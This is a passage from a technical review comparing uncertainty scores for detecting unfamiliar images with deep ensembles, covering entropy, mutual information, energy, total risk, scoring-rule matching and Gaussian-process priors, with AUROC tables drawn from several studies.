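$$\underbrace{E(\bar v)}_{\text{energy of the mean logits}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m E(v_m)}_{\text{average energy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \log\sum_k e^{v_{mk}} - \log\sum_k e^{\bar v_k}}_{\text{Bregman information of the logits}}$$

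The last part is the logit version of Bregman information that Gruber and Buettner use. Averaging the logits first therefore adds to the score a measure of disagreement that averaging the energies leaves out. Both methods outperformed single networks.

The advantage of energy depends on the architecture, however. Fang and colleagues also trained three vision transformers on ImageNet. Transformers process an image as a sequence of small patches, unlike the convolutional DenseNets and ResNets. These are the mean FPR@95 values for single networks, where SUN and Places are collections of scene photographs:

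| OOD images | DenseNet, softmax maximum | DenseNet, energy | Transformer, softmax maximum | Transformer, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 58.4% | 55.3% | 46.7% | 59.3% |
| SUN | 70.4% | 56.1% | 65.1% | 73.6% |
| Places | 72.7% | 62.2% | 68.1% | 77.3% |
| Textures | 66.3% | 51.4% | 61.6% | 59.0% |

Energy did better than the largest softmax probability on all four sets with the DenseNets, but only on Textures with the transformers. Averaging two transformers improved both scores but did not change which one did better on each set. The explanation that ensembles average out detection errors therefore applies to transformers better than the preference for energy does.

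### Other tests of entropy against disagreement

Xia and Bouganis cite the study by Ryabinin and colleagues as an earlier sign that MI does badly on ImageNet. That study actually used reverse MI. These are its results apart from ImageNet-O, as AUROCs:

| OOD images | Entropy, one network | Ensemble entropy | Reverse MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (misleading photographs of known classes) | 85.8% | 88.8% | 86.7% |
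| ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs) | 79.9% | 82.0% | 77.5% |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 83.0% | 86.1% | 84.1% |

Ensemble entropy is ahead on all three, but by only 2 to 4.5 points, and reverse MI beats a single network's entropy on two of them. These images are soft-OOD because the training labels still apply to them. The scores rank in the same order as in Xia and Bouganis, but the measure of disagreement and the kind of shift are different.

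The 2024 experiments by Wang and colleagues, each repeated 15 times, are closer to the original. They used MI itself, five ResNet-50s and images from unknown classes, but their familiar images came mostly from the CIFAR datasets, enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Ensemble entropy | MI | Highest credal entropy | Credal entropy range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 94.8% | 89.6% | 95.4% | 93.8% |
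| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 88.8% | 86.9% | 89.3% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 78.5% | 73.8% | 80.7% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 80.8% | 78.8% | 81.5% | 81.0% |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O | 50.2% | 65.7% | 54.9% | 66.2% |

The last two columns show the scores that Wang and colleagues propose. For each class, they take the lowest and highest probabilities that any member gives. All predictions within those ranges form a credal set. The highest entropy in the set measures total uncertainty, and the difference between the highest and lowest entropies measures epistemic uncertainty.

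Entropy outperforms MI on all four CIFAR pairs, by 1.9 to 5.2 points, and the credal measure of total uncertainty outperforms its epistemic counterpart on the same four. The gap between the credal scores is much smaller, at most 1.7 points, so part of MI's weakness may come from how it measures disagreement. At ImageNet scale, Wang and colleagues tested only ImageNet-O, where the order reverses, as it did for Xia and Bouganis.

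The more recent comparisons are less conclusive. Turkoglu and colleagues found neither score clearly ahead in their vision transformer experiment, and Hofman and colleagues did not test entropy on ImageNet. None of these later studies repeats the comparison between entropy and MI on ordinary unfamiliar photographs at ImageNet scale. Entropy's advantage has therefore held up on smaller images with the same kind of network, but is less certain for transformers.

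Larger networks could make disagreement an even weaker signal. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, grouped 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into smaller ensembles and treated each group's mean prediction as one member. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, their mean predictions became more alike, and both the MI between the groups and its AUROC against SVHN fell. The drop in AUROC was modest, but Kirsch considers it large enough to separate a leading method from a simple entropy baseline.

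Kirsch suggests that a wide network may average over many internal parts in a similar way, so that several wide networks behave like an ensemble of ensembles. He found that MI fell as he widened small networks trained on MNIST, but he notes other possible explanations. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* gives another reason why the amount of disagreement can mislead. If the training objective allows several solutions, disagreement can reflect the size of the random differences at the start of training instead of missing knowledge.

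Lower MI doesn't necessarily mean worse detection. In the MNIST experiment, the wider networks separated digits from pictures of clothing slightly better with either entropy or MI as the score, even though the difference in mean MI between the two kinds of image had shrunk. But Kirsch reports that Fellaji and Pennerath saw detection get significantly worse when they widened similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

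## The case for total risk when the kind of shift is unknown

Mutual information (MI) works well for detecting unfamiliar images on which the ensemble members disagree, and average entropy works well for those on which each member's prediction is uncertain. The person setting up a detector rarely knows in advance which kind will arrive. Based on their image experiments, Kotelevskii and Panov call total risk a safe choice when the kind is unknown.

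There is some reason to expect this from the algebra, because total risk is the sum of Bayes risk and excess risk. Under the log score, the members' estimate of total risk is the expected pairwise cross-entropy, which equals the average entropy plus the expected pairwise KL. Here are the three scores for a two-member ensemble and three images:

| Image | Members' predictions | Average entropy | Expected pairwise KL | Total risk |
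|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but difficult | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) | 0.468 | 0.067 | 0.535 |
| Unfamiliar, members unsure | (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.673 | 0.041 | 0.714 |
| Unfamiliar, members in conflict | (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95) | 0.199 | 1.325 | 1.524 |

Average entropy does not detect the third image, because it is lower for that image than for the familiar one, and the pairwise divergence does not detect the second. Total risk is higher for both unfamiliar images than for the familiar one.

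Adding two scores can also make detection worse. Suppose an unfamiliar image has a Bayes risk and an excess risk of 0.5 each, one familiar image has a Bayes risk of 0.4 and an excess risk of 1.0, and another has the reverse. Each score ranks the unfamiliar image above only one of the two familiar images, so each has an AUROC of 50%. The total risk is 1.0 for the unfamiliar image and 1.4 for both familiar ones, so its AUROC is 0%. Whether total risk is safe therefore depends on the scores that real ensembles produce on real images.

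### Eight comparisons with ensembles of twenty

Kotelevskii and Panov wanted to check whether each estimate measures the kind of uncertainty it is supposed to measure, not to build the best possible detector. They regarded the uncertainty about unfamiliar images as epistemic, so they expected excess risk and total risk to detect such images and Bayes risk to fail.

The figures below come from their 2024 manuscript. The version Kotelevskii and colleagues published in 2025 has a different title and three more authors. Its abstract reports that the measures are useful for detecting OOD and misclassified images, but doesn't single out total risk.

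The experiments used ensembles of 20 networks, trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 with the ResNet18 and VGG19 architectures. Each network trained for 200 epochs, with the log, Brier or spherical score as the loss. The experiments excluded the zero-one score, which is not differentiable, and the negative log score, which made training unstable.

For each training set, the unfamiliar images came from SVHN, the other CIFAR dataset, and blurred versions of both CIFAR datasets. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the 3-by-3 block around it, using a width parameter that ranges from 0.1 to 2 pixels. At 0.1 the picture stays the same. At 2 the average is nearly even, with 13% of the weight on the central pixel and 10% on each corner, which removes a fair amount of detail from a picture 32 pixels wide.

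These AUROCs are for scores that use the same scoring rule as the training loss. Kotelevskii and Panov class the two rows labelled "soft" as soft-OOD because the training labels still apply to those blurred images.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Bayes risk | Excess risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blurred CIFAR-10 (soft) | 84.38% | 87.80% | 85.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blurred CIFAR-100 | 94.48% | 95.65% | 95.42% |
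| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.05% | 90.08% | 90.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.54% | 93.31% | 94.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | Blurred CIFAR-10 | 87.96% | 85.36% | 90.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | Blurred CIFAR-100 (soft) | 71.40% | 77.55% | 74.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 79.35% | 72.70% | 79.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 84.90% | 73.99% | 84.59% |

Excess risk did best on both soft-OOD sets, as expected. On the hard-OOD sets, whose images belong to none of the training classes, Bayes risk did better than excess risk in five of six rows. The largest gap was 10.9 points, for SVHN against CIFAR-100. Total risk came first in one row and second in the other seven. It averaged 86.9% over the eight rows, compared with 86.0% for Bayes risk and 84.6% for excess risk.

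Kotelevskii and Panov recommend total risk when it isn't known whether the images will be soft-OOD or hard-OOD. They conclude that excess risk suits soft-OOD images and that Bayes risk might be better for hard-OOD images. They suggest that excess risk fails on hard-OOD images because the true class probabilities are not well defined there, so the ensemble approximates them badly.

That explanation is incomplete because Bayes risk depends on the same probabilities. If they are meaningless for a house number, so is its estimated Bayes risk, yet that estimate was the best detector. Xia and Bouganis's account, that networks with uncertain predictions rarely disagree strongly, fits both results better.

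### One score in two columns

Each entry in the table is an average over several detectors. The Bayes and total columns each average two estimates, and the excess column averages three, leaving out the one that is always zero. Each entry also averages over the three scoring rules used in training and, apparently, both architectures.

The averaging matters most for the comparison between Bayes risk and total risk. Both averages include the same estimate from the mean prediction, which is the ensemble entropy under the log score, so the gap between the columns is only half the gap between the estimates that differ.

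Kotelevskii and Panov also report the AUROC of each estimate separately, again with matching scoring rules. "BI" stands for Bregman information, which is MI under the log score.

| Familiar, unfamiliar | Bayes risk, from members | Bayes or total risk, from mean | Total risk, from members | BI | Reverse BI | Pairwise divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, blurred CIFAR-10 | 83.26% | 85.49% | 86.30% | 87.63% | 87.93% | 87.84% |
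| CIFAR-10, blurred CIFAR-100 | 93.75% | 95.22% | 95.62% | 95.60% | 95.68% | 95.66% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 91.11% | 90.99% | 90.75% | 90.20% | 89.96% | 90.07% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 94.55% | 94.54% | 94.34% | 93.39% | 93.23% | 93.31% |
| CIFAR-100, blurred CIFAR-10 | 86.74% | 89.18% | 91.45% | 85.83% | 84.48% | 85.76% |
| CIFAR-100, blurred CIFAR-100 | 70.18% | 72.62% | 75.68% | 76.76% | 78.03% | 77.87% |
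| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 79.25% | 79.44% | 79.10% | 73.49% | 71.82% | 72.78% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 84.95% | 84.85% | 84.33% | 75.07% | 72.80% | 74.11% |

The first three columns of scores show, from left to right, what happens as a detector adds disagreement to the members' own uncertainty, first Bregman information and then reverse Bregman information.

Adding both kinds of disagreement raised the AUROC by 1.9 to 5.5 points on the four sets of blurred images and lowered it by 0.2 to 0.6 points on the four sharp sets. The gains were much larger than the losses, which is the best argument for total risk in the manuscript. Using disagreement alone was much riskier, since all three estimates of excess risk scored about 10 points or more below Bayes risk on SVHN against CIFAR-100.

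The argument is stronger for the members' total risk than for ensemble entropy, the usual measure of total uncertainty. The members' version averaged 87.2% over the eight rows and the version from the mean prediction averaged 86.5%. On blurred CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-100, the members' version was ahead by 3.1 points. Under the log score it takes little extra work to compute:

$$T_{\text{members}} = -\sum_{k} \bar p_k \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log p_{jk}\right)$$

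For each class, the detector averages the logarithms of the members' probabilities and multiplies the result by the class's mean probability. It then adds these products across classes. Ensemble entropy instead averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. The difference is largest when one member gives a probability near zero to a class that other members give a high probability. If 10 of 20 members give a class a probability near 1 and the other 10 give it 0.001, the average logarithm is about −3.45, while the logarithm of the mean probability is about −0.69.

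Kotelevskii and Panov also tested whether the choice of estimate matters, and found that none was consistently best. Among the three estimates of excess risk, reverse Bregman information did best in both soft-OOD rows, while Bregman information did best on all four sharp sets and on blurred CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. For Bayes risk, the estimate from the mean prediction averaged 86.5% and the estimate from the members' predictions averaged 85.5%. Their theory might suggest the opposite, since they had argued that the members' predictions give the better estimate of Bayes risk. But the estimate from the mean prediction includes Bregman information, so it may detect unfamiliar images better simply because it also measures disagreement.

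The spread of 7 to 8 points they report with these averages is the variation between the eight rows. The rows differ greatly in difficulty, so the spread doesn't indicate how much the results would change if they retrained the ensembles, and they report no repeated runs. The gaps of a few tenths of a point between Bayes risk and total risk on the sharp sets are too small to rank the two.

### Blurred images or known classes

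The distinction between soft-OOD and hard-OOD images doesn't fit the table perfectly. Blurred CIFAR-100 is hard-OOD for a network trained on CIFAR-10, because it contains classes the network never learned. Excess risk was still the best detector there, at 95.65% against 94.48% for Bayes risk.

Two pairs of rows isolate the effect of the blur. In each pair, the familiar images and the unknown classes stay the same, and only the sharpness of the unfamiliar images changes:

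| Familiar, unfamiliar | Change in Bayes risk AUROC | Change in excess risk AUROC | Change in total risk AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 after blurring | +3.4 | +5.6 | +4.6 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 after blurring | +8.6 | +12.7 | +11.1 |

Blurring helped excess risk more than Bayes risk in both pairs, although the images were hard-OOD before and after. Excess risk may therefore do well on soft-OOD images partly because they are blurred, rather than because their classes are known. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because both soft-OOD sets are blurred. Testing soft-OOD images altered without blur, such as photographs with changed colours, would help to separate them.

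However, the blur explanation also has a problem. Kotelevskii and Panov found that disagreement responded strongly to blurring, but when Wimmer and colleagues reduced the resolution of CIFAR-10 images, which also removes detail, average entropy rose and MI stayed very low. The two treatments differ in strength and in what they leave of the image, and we can't tell from either result how disagreement responds to altered photographs in general.

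How badly excess risk does on new classes also depends on the training set. On sharp images of unknown classes, it trailed Bayes risk by only 1.0 and 1.2 points when the ensemble was trained on CIFAR-10, but by 6.7 and 10.9 points when it was trained on CIFAR-100. This is possibly because CIFAR-100 is harder to learn, so ensemble members already disagree about many familiar images and their disagreement about unfamiliar ones stands out less.

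Another of their experiments shows how disagreement about familiar images can make excess risk a less useful score. They trained a 20-member ensemble on CIFAR-10, leaving the first class out of the training data for two members, the second for another two and the third for two more. Those six members are bound to disagree with the others about familiar images of the missing classes. They then tested how well each risk identified the ensemble's misclassifications. Compared with an ordinary ensemble, the AUROC of excess risk fell from 94.65% to 83.23%, and that of Bayes risk only from 94.53% to 93.73%.

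This supports the explanation only indirectly, because it concerns misclassified images. Results with other ensembles also count against the explanation. Wang and colleagues found that MI scored about 5 points lower than entropy on SVHN with either CIFAR dataset as the training data, so the contrast between the two training sets may be specific to the ensembles that Kotelevskii and Panov trained.

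### How safe total risk is

A safe score should never do much worse than the best alternative. By this standard, total risk is the safest of the three risks in the table. In its worst row, it was 3.4 points below the best of the three, compared with 6.2 points for Bayes risk and 10.9 for excess risk in their worst rows.

The overall averages depend on the mix of test sets, since half of the eight rows use blurred images. Averaging the blurred and sharp sets separately gives:

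| Unfamiliar images | Bayes risk | Excess risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four blurred sets | 84.6% | 86.6% | 86.4% |
| Four sharp sets | 87.5% | 82.5% | 87.3% |

Total risk is within 0.2 points of the best score in both groups. Even if we knew that only sharp pictures of new classes would arrive, we would gain almost nothing by switching to Bayes risk.

But this assumes the detector should flag every blurred picture. In the full-spectrum tests of Zhang and colleagues, flagging blurred pictures of known classes would be an error. By that standard, a lower AUROC on the two soft-OOD sets would be better, and Bayes risk had the lowest. Without those two rows, total risk still has a slightly higher mean AUROC than Bayes risk, 89.2% against 88.7%, but its extra sensitivity to blur could cause more false alarms on poor photographs of familiar things. Whether total risk is the safer choice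 therefore depends partly on the detector's purpose. A camera system that should report a dirty lens needs to flag blurred pictures, while an app that identifies dogs may do better to classify them.

The datasets in these experiments also contain few familiar but ambiguous images, which worry supporters of MI most because total risk, like entropy, can flag them. Kotelevskii and Panov note that the standard CIFAR datasets contain very little aleatoric uncertainty. They made noisy versions by randomly swapping labels between certain pairs of classes. In the usual numbering of CIFAR-10, one of these pairs is cars and horses. A network trained on these labels should be unsure about every car and every horse, however sharp the picture, and a detector based on total risk might flag many of them.

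A test with these ensembles would show how well total risk detects OOD images when some of the familiar images are ambiguous. The noisy versions were used only for detecting misclassified images, where Bayes risk and total risk both did better than excess risk. That result doesn't establish which score is better for OOD detection, because giving ambiguous images high scores helps find likely mistakes but makes unfamiliar images harder to pick out.

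The evidence also comes from a narrow range of images. All are 32 by 32 pixels, the unknown classes come from only three datasets, and the only alteration tested is one kind of blur. The results support total risk over excess risk for tests like these. They are weaker evidence about large photographs, for which Xia and Bouganis found that adding MI to average entropy made little difference on average.

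### Matching the score to the training loss

Total risk requires a choice of scoring rule, and so does every other score in the framework. Kotelevskii and Panov tested whether the rule should be the same as the training loss. They computed the risks with five rules (log, Brier, zero-one, spherical and negative log) for networks trained with each of their three losses. Averaging their results over the eight OOD comparisons gives:

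| Risk | Mean AUROC, same rule | Mean AUROC, other rules | Largest loss in one comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 86.0% | 85.8% | 0.5 points |
| Excess | 84.6% | 80.1% | 8.7 points |
| Total | 86.9% | 85.8% | 2.6 points |

All the AUROCs were well above 50% with the same rule, but some fell below 50% with other rules, which is worse than a random ranking. The same rule gave better averages in 22 of the 24 combinations of a risk and a pair of datasets, and the differences in the other two were tiny.

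Excess risk dropped most when the rule changed, and nearly all the large drops occurred with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. Total risk was no longer ahead of Bayes risk. The members' total risk, which did best with the same rule, dropped more than the version computed from the mean prediction. On SVHN against CIFAR-100, it fell from 84.3% to 79.3%, while the mean-prediction version stayed at about 85%. Over all eight comparisons with other rules, the mean-prediction version scored 86.4% and the members' version 85.3%. The mean prediction is therefore the better choice for someone who doesn't know which loss a network was trained with.

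It may seem odd that the loss matters at all, since networks that learned the true class probabilities perfectly would give the same output whichever strictly proper rule they trained with. Real networks fall short of this, and different rules penalise different errors. Suppose one member gives an unlikely class a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.000001. With the first as the truth and the second as the prediction, these are the contributions of that class to the excess risk:

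| Rule | Contribution to excess risk |
|---|---|
| Brier | 0.000001 |
| Log | 0.0069 |
| Negative log | 992 |

Training a network with the Brier score gives almost no penalty for errors in such small probabilities. If a detector then uses the negative log score to measure disagreement, arbitrary differences between tiny probabilities can dominate the result. This is a plausible reason for the poor results with mismatched rules, though Kotelevskii and Panov did not test it.

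The negative log score gave the most erratic results, but it was not responsible for the whole effect. Some combinations still did badly without it, especially those that used other rules to score networks trained with the spherical loss.

The comparison is still flawed, because two of the scoring rules appear only in mismatched combinations. Three combinations of loss and rule match and twelve don't. Six of those twelve use the zero-one or negative log score, and none of the networks was trained with either. If the zero-one score is a poor measure of disagreement, as the results of Hofman and colleagues suggest, it would lower the mismatched average even if matching made no difference. A fairer test would use only the log, Brier and spherical scores, and apply each to networks trained with each of the three.

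The practical advice to match the uncertainty score to the training loss is still reasonable, because following it has no drawback. Most classifiers are trained with the log score, so for them it means using entropies, cross-entropies and Kullback–Leibler divergences. Matching may also explain some of MI's lead over the Brier and zero-one versions in the experiments by Hofman and colleagues, if their networks were trained with the usual log loss.

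### Which model makes the prediction

The estimates from Kotelevskii and Panov treat the ensemble as a whole, through its mean prediction or an average over all its members. But a system may classify images with one particular network and use the others only to judge its uncertainty. Schweighofer and colleagues cover this case by grouping uncertainty measures according to the predicting model and the approximation of the truth. Each can be one given network, the ensemble's mean prediction or a random member of the ensemble, which gives nine combinations.

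Kotelevskii and Panov calculate aleatoric uncertainty from the approximate truth, so it doesn't depend on the prediction, whereas Schweighofer and colleagues calculate it from the predicting model. In their version based on the most probable class, aleatoric uncertainty is one minus the predicting model's highest probability. Total uncertainty is one minus the probability that the predicting model gives to the class that is most probable under the approximate truth. Epistemic uncertainty is total uncertainty minus aleatoric uncertainty.

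Suppose three networks see a coarse thumbnail and give "cat" and "dog" probabilities of (0.7, 0.3), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.9). Their mean prediction is (0.4, 0.6). If the first network makes the predictions, its aleatoric uncertainty is 0.3. With the mean as the truth, the first-ranked class is "dog", to which the first network gives only 0.3, so its total uncertainty is 0.7. The results for other choices are:

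| Predicting model | Aleatoric | Total, mean as truth | Total, random member as truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.567 |
| Mean prediction | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.467 |
| Random member | 0.267 | 0.4 | 0.467 |

With the mean prediction as the approximate truth, epistemic uncertainty is 0.4 for the first network, zero for the mean prediction and 0.133 for a random member. The last value is the zero-one Bregman information of the three predictions. Four of the nine combinations use only the mean prediction and random members, and their epistemic values match Kotelevskii and Panov's four estimates of excess risk. The other five use a particular network as the predicting model, the approximate truth or both.

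The distinction matters when the first network is the one in use. Its prediction of "cat" conflicts with the other two networks' predictions, which raises its total uncertainty to 0.7. The mean prediction already includes the other networks' predictions, so its total uncertainty is only 0.4. A detector for a single deployed network and a detector for the whole ensemble can thus give the same image different scores, even when both are meant to measure total uncertainty.

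Schweighofer and colleagues evaluated their measures on a broad set of tasks. On in-distribution data, they found it important to choose a measure that fits the predicting model. On OOD data, they found that epistemic measures have limitations, which agrees with Kotelevskii and Panov's results on sharp images of unknown classes. This agreement makes it less likely that excess risk is weak only with one team's ensembles. It doesn't establish that total risk is the best alternative, because a weakness in epistemic measures is just as good a reason to use average entropy.

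They also report that how far the measures can be separated varies substantially between in-distribution and OOD data. Two scores that rank familiar images almost identically may therefore rank unfamiliar ones quite differently. A developer who has only familiar images can't conclude from the scores' agreement on those images that the choice between total risk and its parts is unimportant.

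## The case that label uncertainty cannot identify unfamiliar inputs

Mutual information (MI), entropy and total risk all measure uncertainty about an image's label. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to all three because a detector has to determine whether the image comes from the training distribution. A classifier can be sure of its label for an image from outside that distribution and unsure about one from within it.

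In one example, LeNet-5, a small image network, was trained to tell CIFAR-10's automobiles from its trucks and then shown dogs. It classified dogs as trucks with high confidence, nearly the same as for real trucks. Dogs obviously differ from trucks, but training did not push the network to learn those differences, since they would not have helped it separate trucks from automobiles.

With two classes, entropy and the largest softmax probability rank images identically, so switching between them would not help here. Disagreement between networks might help if other networks classified the same dogs as automobiles. The example has only one network, so it does not rule this out.

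### Unsure about familiar images, sure about unfamiliar ones

Li and colleagues looked for both kinds of error on ImageNet. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes but have only one official label. They used human annotations listing every label that applied to find the photographs with more than one. Several networks, including a very large one pretrained on internet-scale data, were clearly more uncertain about these than about the rest.

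They then tried to separate the same photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from ImageNet's larger parent collection in classes that don't overlap with the 1,000 training classes. The AUROC was only about 60%. Supporters of MI would expect this, since they subtract the average entropy to account for ambiguous familiar images. The scores came from single networks, so the experiment doesn't show whether MI would have done better.

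The opposite error was common too. On the "striped" class of the Textures dataset, every label-based score they tried was close to chance, because the networks were as confident about stripes as about familiar photographs. They also measured FPR@95 for 14 networks, here the share of unfamiliar images accepted. These are some of the results for the largest softmax probability:

| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures | iNaturalist |
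|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 71.0% | 73.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 66.2% | 70.3% |
| Small vision transformer (ViT-S/16) | 79.7% | 67.2% | 72.6% |
| Very large vision transformer (ViT-G/14, DINOv2) | 56.2% | 48.0% | 44.8% |

The average over all 14 networks and the three sets was 66.5%. Xia and Bouganis found almost the same average for single networks on their own test sets, despite a mean AUROC of 84.5%. A score can therefore rank images far better than chance and still miss most of the unfamiliar images at a threshold that flags few familiar ones.

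A better score might not remove all of this error. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each network's internal features to tell ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, using labelled examples of both, which no real detector has. Even with the largest network, its AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible for any method that uses the features, including label-based scores, which depend on the features through the logits. That claim is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate images that a linear one cannot.

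### A pigeon has no true cat probability

It is also unclear what the scores estimate for images of unknown classes. Excess risk depends on the true class probabilities $\eta$, such as the shares of cats and dogs among the animals that could have produced a coarse thumbnail. These shares don't exist for an image of a pigeon, which is neither a cat nor a dog.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that the process that generates the labels defines their probabilities only for inputs it can produce. A network accepts a much larger range of inputs. For example, a digit classifier given pictures of clothes will still return probabilities for the ten digits.

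We could assign the pigeon some probabilities by convention, but the excess risk would then depend on the convention. Suppose the classifier predicts (0.9, 0.1) for cat and dog. These are its excess risks under the log score:

| Probabilities assigned to the pigeon | Excess risk of predicting (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.511 |
| (0, 1) | 2.303 |

With an even split, which may seem the natural choice, a classifier that predicted (0.5, 0.5) would have no excess risk. Its uncertainty about the pigeon would then count as aleatoric, as if the picture showed an ambiguous cat or dog.

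An ensemble still produces a score for the pigeon, because its estimates use the members' predictions in place of $\eta$. The score measures how much the members differ, which can be useful, but it does not estimate any expected loss. This problem affects only hard-OOD images, since a blurred image of a dog still has class probabilities.

### Agreement far from the data

Disagreement could still detect unfamiliar images without estimating a true risk, if the ensemble members disagree about them. Nothing in training makes them disagree, because the loss depends only on their predictions for the training images. The members also share those images, an architecture and a training procedure, so they can generalize in the same way to images that none of them has seen.

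A two-class linear classifier shows how. Let each image have two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with the cats near (−2, 0) and the dogs near (2, 0). Two ensemble members compute the probability of "dog" by applying $1/(1+e^{-z})$ to slightly different logits:

$$z_1 = 2x_1 + 0.2x_2, \qquad z_2 = 2x_1 - 0.2x_2$$

Both classify the training images correctly. Here are their predictions for two familiar images and three that are far from any training data:

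| Image | Features | Dog probabilities | Ensemble entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | (2, 0) | 0.982 and 0.982 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Difficult dog | (0.5, 0) | 0.731 and 0.731 | 0.582 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | (20, 0) | 1.000 and 1.000 | 0.000 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | (20, 20) | 1.000 and 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unfamiliar | (0, 20) | 0.982 and 0.018 | 0.693 | 0.603 |

Only the last of the three unfamiliar images looks suspicious. The other two have lower entropy than a typical dog image. Using total risk, which adds disagreement to entropy, doesn't help because the disagreement is zero.

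The members give different labels only where $|x_2|$ is more than ten times $|x_1|$, which covers about 6% of the directions from the centre. In every other direction, both members become more confident of the same class farther from the centre. Adding members would help only if their boundaries pointed in clearly different directions, and the training data prevent that.

The last layer of a nonlinear network is still linear in the features below it, and D'Angelo and Henning found similar behaviour in small nonlinear networks. They sampled 20 points from two clusters in a plane and drew many plausible networks from the Bayesian posterior. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, disagreed little in parts of the plane without data, while networks with two less common activations disagreed much more there.

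### What the prior assumes

D'Angelo and Henning attribute the difference to the prior over functions, which describes how likely each function is before training, given the network's architecture and distribution of initial weights. Bayesian inference discards functions that conflict with the data. The remaining functions disagree far from the data only if the prior already included functions that fit the data but give different predictions there.

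They tested this with Gaussian processes, which define such priors directly through a kernel $k(x, x')$ that says how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. Very wide Bayesian networks turn into Gaussian processes, with a kernel that depends on the architecture. For regression, the posterior then has an exact formula, so crude approximations cannot be to blame for poor behaviour. Its variance at a new input is

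$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x, x) - \sum_i \beta_i(x)\, k(x, x_i)$$

where the $x_i$ are the training inputs and the $\beta_i$ are weights that depend on the data and on $x$. The uncertainty starts at its prior level, $k(x,x)$, and the training inputs reduce it.

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel gives every input the same prior variance and falls quickly with distance, so a training input reduces uncertainty only near itself. With a length scale of 1, a noise variance of 0.02 and one training input, the posterior variance is 0.02 at that input, 0.64 at a distance of 1, and above 0.999 at a distance of 3. Uncertainty therefore behaves roughly like a constant minus the density of the training data, which makes it suitable for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

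Unlike the RBF kernel, the ReLU kernel has a prior variance that depends on where the input is, and it does not simply fall with distance. When the training data lay on two concentric rings, the ReLU networks were not especially uncertain in the empty centre or in the gap between the rings, while the model with the RBF kernel was.

On images, though, this theoretical advantage disappeared. They took pairs of MNIST digits, fitted Gaussian processes to 1,000 training images per pair, and used the posterior standard deviation to detect either the other eight digits or pictures of clothes:

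| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, length scale 5 | 99.5% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| ReLU, one layer | 98.9% | 88.4% | 99.5% |

The gap on the other digits is much smaller than the variation between pairs of digits, and the ReLU kernel did better on clothes. D'Angelo and Henning suggest that pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity between images. Some unfamiliar images were closer to the training images than some test images of the training digits were, so no length scale could separate them all. The experiment supports their claim that Bayesian inference does not guarantee good detection, but it also shows that a model can still detect some kinds of unfamiliar image very well when its prior lacks the desired properties.

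They see a further conflict between detection and generalisation. When they fitted 35 noisy points from a sine curve, a periodic prior gave a test error of 0.014, about half the RBF kernel's 0.029. But it also gave confident predictions far outside the data, because it implied that the curve would keep repeating. Li and colleagues make a related point about image networks, which are designed and trained to keep predictions stable when a picture shifts or changes slightly. This stability works against using the predictions to detect altered pictures.

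### More data and larger networks

Li and colleagues argue against using epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar images because it falls as a model sees more data. With unlimited familiar data, they say, the posterior would shrink to one set of parameters and MI would be zero for every image, including unfamiliar ones.

In their experiment, they trained a linear layer to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks from the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They used a Laplace approximation to the posterior over the layer's weights. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network.

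Whether this happens in general depends on how far the training data narrow down the possible functions. In an example from D'Angelo and Henning, only two functions are possible, they differ at every input, and one of them generates the labels. Data from a small region are then enough to identify the right function, which removes all uncertainty, even outside that region. A small linear layer is similar, because its few weights control its predictions everywhere.

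A flexible network can have many functions that agree on all familiar images and differ elsewhere. D'Angelo and Henning note that disagreement outside the range of the training data may then remain even with unlimited data. They doubt that it should be called "epistemic", since more data from the same source would not reduce it. But this disagreement is what is useful for detection, so the argument from unlimited data is strong against a last-layer approximation and weaker against deep ensembles, whose members differ in every layer.

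Larger networks might lose disagreement in another way. Kirsch, whose experiments showed MI falling when groups of networks acted as single members, describes the loss with an exact identity:

$$\text{MI of all networks} = \text{MI between groups} + \text{average MI within groups}$$

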